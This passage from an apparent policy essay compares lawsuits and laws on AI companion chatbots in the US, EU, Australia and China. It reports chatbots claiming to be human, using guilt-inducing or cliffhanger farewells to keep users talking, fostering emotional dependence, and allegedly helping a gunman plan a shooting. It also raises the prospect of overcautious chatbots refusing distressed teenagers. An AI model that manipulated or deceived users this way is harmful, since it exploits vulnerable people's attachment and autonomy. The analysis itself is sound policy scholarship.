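Private plaintiffs had brought many suits before the states did. One is a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In court, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow argues in reply that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

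Feed plaintiffs and chatbot plaintiffs have to prove different things. A feed plaintiff has to show that features which millions of people use safely injured her in particular, and that the posts, her family or her school don't explain the injury. A chatbot plaintiff can often show a jury the chatbot's exact words. That makes it easier to prove what the product did, but not what the user would have done without it. OpenAI's argument about the gunman has no close parallel in K.G.M.'s case, because there the injured person was the user.

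Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns against celebrating the verdicts. One reason for caution is that infinite scroll doesn't hold people's attention if the posts are dull, so a jury that says it is punishing design may be punishing content. The risk is greater with companion chatbots because a company worried about lawsuits could have its chatbot end every conversation about sadness, including the helpful ones.

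European plaintiffs will have a clearer basis for treating chatbots as products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product and medically recognized psychological harm as damage. Plaintiffs will still have to show a defect and, in most cases, that it caused the harm.

### Bernstein's case for recalls

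Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, and Bernstein wants regulators to act earlier. She identifies three layers of harm: missing safeguards, designs that create dependence, and the loss of social skills. In her view, most laws address only the first. She would regulate AI companions somewhat like drugs and medical devices. US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use, but Bernstein would have them look at the software's effect on health instead.

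Bernstein would require a company to show before launch that its companion stays within safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. For products already on the market, recalls would be the main tool. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because manufacturers know that an agency can force one. Bernstein would give some agency the power to force recalls of companions too, and require companies to report harms and changes in use. Carmakers already fix some faults through remote software updates, and a companion's maker could do the same.

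She also argues that bills described as bans on companions for minors are recalls, because they don't cover customer-service and travel bots, and a company can return to the market after redesigning its product. She notes that over a third of applications for new drugs first get a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

Bernstein wants a uniform rule mainly because a company that makes its product less engaging loses users to competitors that don't. Meta's settlement suggests that this concern is real, since its daily limit for minors falls from two hours to one only if other platforms accept similar terms. But Bernstein goes too far in saying that no company can act safely alone. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat on its own, though families were suing it at the time, and the well-being app Flourish produced no manipulative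 farewells when De Freitas and colleagues tested it.

### Objections to the recall and to age checks

A recalled car is still a car after it is repaired. But a bill that prohibits any simulated companionship for minors bans the product Bernstein is worried about, because a redesigned companion could return only if it were no longer a companion. Her own proposal avoids this problem by setting standards that a companion could in principle meet. The bills would need a similar route to approval for "recall" to describe them accurately.

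Those standards also require evidence that hardly exists. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 SD in time spent with friends. Large companies could afford that, but small ones might not be able to. A trial of a few weeks may be too short for displacement to appear. Products also change quickly. Meta released eight new versions of its character model in under a year, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new trial.

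Bernstein overstates the existing evidence. She writes that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, citing OpenAI's research on affective use of ChatGPT, but that research found only a correlation. She could answer that drug regulators put the burden of proof on the company, so uncertainty is a reason to wait before selling. That argument is reasonable for new products aimed at children, but less persuasive when applied to companions that adults already use and say help them.

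Remote updates make recalls easy, but they also caused much grief among users of Replika and ChatGPT. Bernstein treats that distress as a reason to act before more people become attached. The distress is also a reason to give existing users notice and phase the product out gradually, unless the danger is immediate.

To keep minors out, a company has to estimate or verify adults' ages too, so it collects more data about people who may be confiding in the product. Some teenagers will lie or borrow an adult's account. Wu thinks age restrictions can apply to companions but, like takedown rules, are only as effective as the technology that enforces them.

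Bernstein replies that the law should exclude minors by default and hold the company responsible for a weak system, even if some minors get through. For companies based abroad, she would have Apple and Google remove apps that break the rules, and might also restrict payments. That would stop many casual downloads, but it wouldn't reach a website or a model that a determined 16-year-old runs on his own computer, and those may have fewer safeguards than the removed app.

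She rejects parental consent as an alternative because children get around it and companies have little incentive to enforce it. New York and California both rely on parental consent in their feed laws. If she is right, those laws already have this weakness, and companion laws modeled on them would have it too.

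## Can law regulate a relationship with a machine?

Since 2025, several governments have written laws specifically for AI companions. A law can control what the company does to encourage the student's attachment to Theo, who may use the product, and what the company has to report, though it can't stop her from feeling attached. Fraser and colleagues divide such rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep out certain users or stop certain content. Relational measures target harmful patterns between a user and a chatbot, such as growing dependence. Accountability measures give regulators, courts or the public some power over the company.

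### The first companion laws

Three early sets of rules combine these groups differently:

| | Access and content | The relationship | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Notice that the user is talking to software, at the start and every three hours | No regular reports |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Similar, plus no sexually explicit material for known minors | Notice if a reasonable person could be misled; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue; yearly reports on suicide prevention |
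| Australia's online safety code (2025) | Age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk | Almost nothing explicit | Risk assessments, complaint systems, yearly reports, safety staff |

The two American laws also define companions differently. California exempts a chatbot "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity, so ChatGPT appears to be covered. New York exempts one "primarily designed and marketed for" such tasks, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT is covered. Most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so this wording could determine whether a law applies to most relational agents or only to a small minority.

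Australia's code applies to services that could produce harmful content, whether or not they simulate companionship. An AI companion that never mentioned self-harm or sex could make someone dependent without breaking the code. The code also covers sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to comply. This gives the regulator some influence over models that people run on their own computers, though not over copies they have already downloaded.

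Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's approach the most balanced, because industry drafts the code and a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approves and enforces it. They disclose that one of them has an honorary advisory role with the Commissioner. They would add relational measures like OpenAI's, which include moving severely distressed users to a less emotive model and alerting parents. OpenAI adopted these measures voluntarily, so it can drop them, and outsiders can't easily check how well they work.

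Some users dislike this kind of measure because it can make a companion colder, which can feel like a rejection. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for months or years. One of them, whom ChatGPT had moved into its safety system, felt stigmatized "just for having a feeling" and punished by the change of tone. Another preferred fixed disclaimers that left the conversation alone. The participants came from online companion communities, so the interviews can't show how common such reactions are, and rerouting may still protect people in a crisis.

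Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. Just Security reports that they add limits for minors on manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. No American law yet includes a general ban on making adults dependent on a machine.

### New York's twelve banned features

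New York has since gone much further for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second companion law on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), which also takes effect on January 1. The law bars companies from offering twelve listed features to users under 18 (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*).

If the student is under 18, Theo has at least four of them. He is a fictional human who claims to have emotions, he implies that he has a personal relationship with her, he makes emotional appeals, and he uses personal information from an earlier session when he asks about her exam. Telling her that the exam was unfair might count as flattery, which is also on the list. A chatbot could comply with all twelve rules and still be useful, but it would lack the traits that define Theo.

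The evidence for these bans varies. Kirk's trial supports limits on simulated emotion and claims of a relationship, and Ibrahim's results give some support to the ban on flattery. Kirk's trial gives weaker support to the limit on memory, though privacy is another reason for that limit.

The memory rule could also backfire. It prohibits using information about a minor's health or personal life that the chatbot learned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a girl wrote on Monday that she wanted to die, the rule, read literally, would prevent the chatbot from taking that into account on Tuesday. Harm that builds up over many conversations would become harder to notice. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law and should clarify this point.

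The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Customer-service and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo against an earlier version, objected that the definition included homework tools and coding assistants. The broad definition matters less than it would in a law banning the whole product, because a homework tool can stay available to minors if it avoids the twelve features.

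Some of those features are harder to identify. If an AI tutor writes that a student's second paragraph is her best, that could be flattery, a personal opinion or feedback. In LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns that the law doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might make its tutor so bland that students stop using it.

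California took a different approach in SB 1119, signed on September 10. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. LaCasse adds that it prohibits emotionally manipulative behavior and requires testing and independent audits. Audits could catch problems that nobody thought to list. On the same day, California regulated feeds in a separate law that makes platforms either remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or exclude those users.

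### China's rule against dependence

China's national rule, in force since July 15, 2026, protects adults as well as children from dependence. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* provides a full translation. The rule covers services offered to the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style, and that provide "continuous emotional interaction", such as care or companionship. Customer service, education, work assistants and similar tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The draft was broader and also banned simulating elderly users' relatives, but the government dropped that ban.

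Companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or harm users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. A separate article prohibits companies from designing a service with the goal of replacing social interaction or making people dependent. A company that trained a chatbot for longer conversations, as Chai did, could have trouble arguing that it had neither goal.

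The rule bans virtual relatives, virtual partners and other virtual intimate relationships for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service the rule covers. Companies must identify minors and offer them a mode with time limits and reminders of the real world. They must also let guardians block particular characters.

The company must tell all users that they are dealing with AI. It must repeat this prominently if someone shows signs of overdependence, and after two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been on the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. If someone clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

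A company must submit a safety assessment to its provincial regulator when it launches such a service, adds related functions or makes major technical changes. It must also submit one if it has more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment includes training data, crisis response, how long people use the service, and protections for minors and the elderly. App stores must check that the company has completed it. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though preventing it is a main purpose of the rule.

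The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and that maximum applies only if someone's life or health has been harmed. The power to suspend a service is a much greater threat to a company the size of ByteDance, which may explain why the largest platforms acted so quickly. Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, removed user-built personas on June 30, about two weeks before Doubao and Qwen.

The rule doesn't prohibit adults from having a virtual partner, but these companies removed adults' personas too. Users can still confide in the assistants that the companies kept. If Chinese users who want company mostly turn to assistants, as British users do, the companies may have removed the most visible relationships and left most of the others in place.

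Compliance has been uneven. ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, has a minor mode that offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But when Just Security examined the app's privacy policy, the policy stated only that the app "may" verify ages, and a user could enter the restricted mode by saying they were a minor. Minors can also register with an adult's identity number. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to services that regulators watch less closely.

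### Who counts as a companion?

China's rule leaves companies to work out what "continuous emotional interaction" means. The US Senate's GUARD Act has a more detailed definition, and that definition matters more because the bill would ban minors from AI companions. Companies would have to verify that every companion user is an adult, and couldn't rely on users to state their own age.

Hinduja quotes the version that a Senate committee approved. A chatbot is a companion if, in a way that simulates a sustained personal relationship or an emotional interaction, it meets either of two conditions:

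- **A:** it persistently suggests affection or attachment toward the user, or it engages in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures.
- **B:** it has a persistent identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

Applying this to three products gives different degrees of certainty:

| Product | Condition A | Condition B | A companion? |
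|---|---|---|---|
| Theo, in a companion app | Yes, he expresses affection | Yes, he is a fictional character | Yes |
| An assistant that only corrects essays | No | It has a name, but probably doesn't present itself as a social entity | Probably not |
| The same assistant after a teenager starts confiding in it | Yes, if it responds to her disclosures | Unclear | Probably, if its sympathy counts as simulating emotional interaction |

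The third case is the problem because the company sold the same software to both teenagers, and only one of them used it as a companion. Since the company can't know in advance who will confide in the assistant, it would have to either verify everyone's age and exclude all minors or train the assistant to avoid emotional conversations. The assistant might then refuse to talk to a teenager who wrote that she felt desperate.

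Hinduja objects that condition A depends on what the user does, so a product could become a companion under the bill as soon as a girl types that she had a bad day. Hinduja also argues that condition B would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini just because each has a name and a consistent character. This second objection goes a little too far, because the bill also requires the chatbot to present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity, and to simulate a relationship or emotional interaction. But "social entity" is vague enough to worry a company's lawyers.

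Hinduja would require a product to meet both conditions, and would also consider the company's choices, such as how much the product remembers, whether it presents a character as a friend, and whether its lines are meant to make users feel bad about leaving. Under this version, Theo would still count as a companion, but the essay corrector would not. The assistant a teenager confides in probably would not count either, unless the company had designed it to act like a friend.

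That outcome keeps the assistant available to her, but it is hard to reconcile with Hinduja's own main example. Adam Raine reportedly began by using ChatGPT for homework and confided in it only later. Hinduja argues that the law should therefore address what a system does far into a conversation, whatever its product category. If so, the narrower definition should determine only which products minors can't use. Hinduja's other proposals, such as safety tests of long conversations and a ban on encouraging secrecy, would need to apply to general-purpose assistants too. New York's new law has this broad coverage, though it bans many more features than Hinduja proposes.

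The GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on April 30, 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by early August. A House version uses the original, broader definition. Congress is also divided over other bills. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a child safety package in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals on addictive design and chatbots.

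Another Senate draft, proposed in September, would impose a duty of care on AI companies generally and displace state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Until Congress acts, the states are setting most of the rules. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots in September 2025, but nearly a year later this hadn't led to a rule or an enforcement action.

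### Telling people what they already know

Almost all these laws require that users be told they are talking to AI, as does Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which treats chatbots as a limited risk. The idea is that people become too attached because they mistake software for a person, so correcting the mistake should help.

Most users don't mistake a chatbot for a person. Fraser and colleagues cite research finding that people can respond emotionally to a chatbot while fully aware of what it is, and may choose to imagine it as human because they enjoy the conversation more. In the loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still felt less lonely afterwards. One of Eom's participants regularly reminded himself that he was addressing a language model, and others could describe the risks of dependence in detail, but they kept using their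 companions.

This evidence is indirect. None of these studies randomly assigned companion users to get reminders or not, though a company could run that experiment cheaply. Reminders could have a small benefit that interviews would miss. They could also hurt someone who feels she has nobody else to talk to and then sees a message that nobody is there.

Reminders based on session length can also miss an attachment that grows through short conversations. If the student talks to Theo for twenty minutes every evening, she will spend twenty hours with him over sixty evenings without triggering China's two-hour reminder. New York's 2025 law would at least require a notice at the start of a conversation, though she would probably stop reading it within a week.

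Notices are more useful for people who really are deceived. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, note that chatbots have claimed to be real people, and that a label does little good if the chatbot's behavior contradicts it. A rule that a chatbot may never claim to be human when someone sincerely asks would directly address such claims. Teo and colleagues also want companies to explain how they train their chatbots and what the risks are. That would tell users something new, but information may not be enough to change a habit based on emotion.

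### Specific bans or a general duty?

Lawmakers can instead regulate what the company does. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already prohibits manipulative AI that materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

In De Freitas's experiment, a cliffhanger farewell kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral one. Even if it worked every evening for a year, it would take up only about eight hours of a user's time, and a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that harm can accumulate, but Teo and colleagues find little guidance on how to assess it. They also note that the article concerns decisions, while a relationship may change a person gradually without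 any one decision standing out.

Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban could protect a lonely teenager because of her age. It applies less clearly to an adult who had no such vulnerability at first but became dependent through months of conversation. Teo and colleagues call this an "emergent" vulnerability and argue that most law covers only vulnerabilities that can be identified in advance.

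Rules against specific acts avoid many of these difficulties. Some of the best candidates concern how a companion responds when a user tries to leave. A ban on simulated abandonment, like the ones in Washington and Oregon, should cover a companion that makes a teenager feel guilty for saying goodbye, but it might not cover one that uses a cliffhanger to keep the teenager talking. China's rule is better drafted for this because it prohibits obstructing a user's exit by prolonging the interaction, whatever emotion the company uses. A regulator could test compliance by saying goodbye to the companion a few hundred times and reading the replies. Users would lose very little, since they could keep the companion and come back whenever they liked.

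Companies can evade such rules by using tactics that aren't on the list. Fraser and colleagues therefore want an open-ended duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that companies have power over the people who rely on them, and that the law already places special duties on others who benefit from someone's reliance.

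Suppose Theo's maker finds that a warmer version brings more users back but leaves them sadder when conversations end. This may not be on any list, but under a duty of care the company would have to consider whether releasing that version was reasonable. A court might still find this difficult to judge, because Kirk's trial found this kind of sadness but no measurable effect of warmth on emotional health. A judge would have to decide whether the sadness was itself a harm. The court could consider the details of the case, but companies wouldn't know in advance how it would rule.

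Companies would press for more certainty and might get it. Fraser and colleagues note that Britain first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them. Fraser and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies develop guidance together, while courts keep the power to look beyond that guidance.

In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, Huntington offers another justification for regulation. Family law already treats relationships as more than a private matter. The state supports good ones and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. Huntington sees a similar imbalance between technology companies and people with AI companions. Huntington also notes that human therapists need a license, while companions sold for therapy have faced no comparable check.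 In a polarized country, Huntington adds, state laws and rules for minors are more likely to succeed than federal laws or rules for adults, which fits what has happened so far.

The analogy has limits. Family law mostly leaves adults free to stay in relationships that their friends think are bad for them, so lawmakers who followed it closely might do little about an adult who was unhappy with a companion but chose to keep it. However, they could restrict the company behind Theo more than family law restricts a spouse. A spouse has his own interests in a marriage and a right to a private life, whereas the company has only a commercial interest, so limiting its conduct intrudes less.

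### What these rules could cost users

Adults have a reasonable claim to decide how they spend their evenings and whom or what they confide in. Teo and colleagues point out that most documented interactions with companions are harmless and that some people value them greatly. Eom's participants rejected both prohibition and a total absence of rules. Several supported age limits, and their objections were often to how companies carried out such measures. On the current evidence, restricting adults' access seems hard to justify, but there is a good case for stopping companies from obstructing adults who want to leave.

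In the United States, rules about what a companion may write also raise free-speech problems, which no appeals court has resolved for chatbots. Limiting a law to minors makes it easier to defend but doesn't guarantee that it will survive. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech. New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" could face a similar challenge. Another reason for caution is that a government that can decide how a companion talks about feelings may also want to decide how it talks about politics. In China's rule, the article that bans inducing dependence also bans content contrary to "core socialist values".

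Protecting people from dependence also reduces their privacy. A company can't remind a user that she is becoming too dependent unless its software checks what she writes, or how often, for signs of dependence. Many of these warnings could be false alarms. China's rule also requires users to supply information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. California's parental alerts could save lives, but the student is afraid of her father's anger, and a girl in her position might stop confiding in anyone if she knew he could be alerted.

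Age checks create further records. One of Eom's participants supported age limits but objected to attaching names and birth dates to accounts. Hinduja wants phones and tablets to send apps an age range without revealing the user's identity, so that each AI company doesn't collect its own set of identity documents. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies must generally delete the information immediately after the check.

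Sudden withdrawal is the harm that lawmakers could most easily reduce. China's rule requires advance notice when a service closes but sets no minimum period, so Doubao and Qwen could give only ten days. The rule does give users a right to copy their chat records. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with adequate notice.

New York's new law has no transition period for existing relationships. Companies had 65 days between its signing and January 1, 2027, to remove the banned features for minors, and the law doesn't require them to warn those users. A 15-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for two years could find on New Year's Day that it no longer claims to know her.
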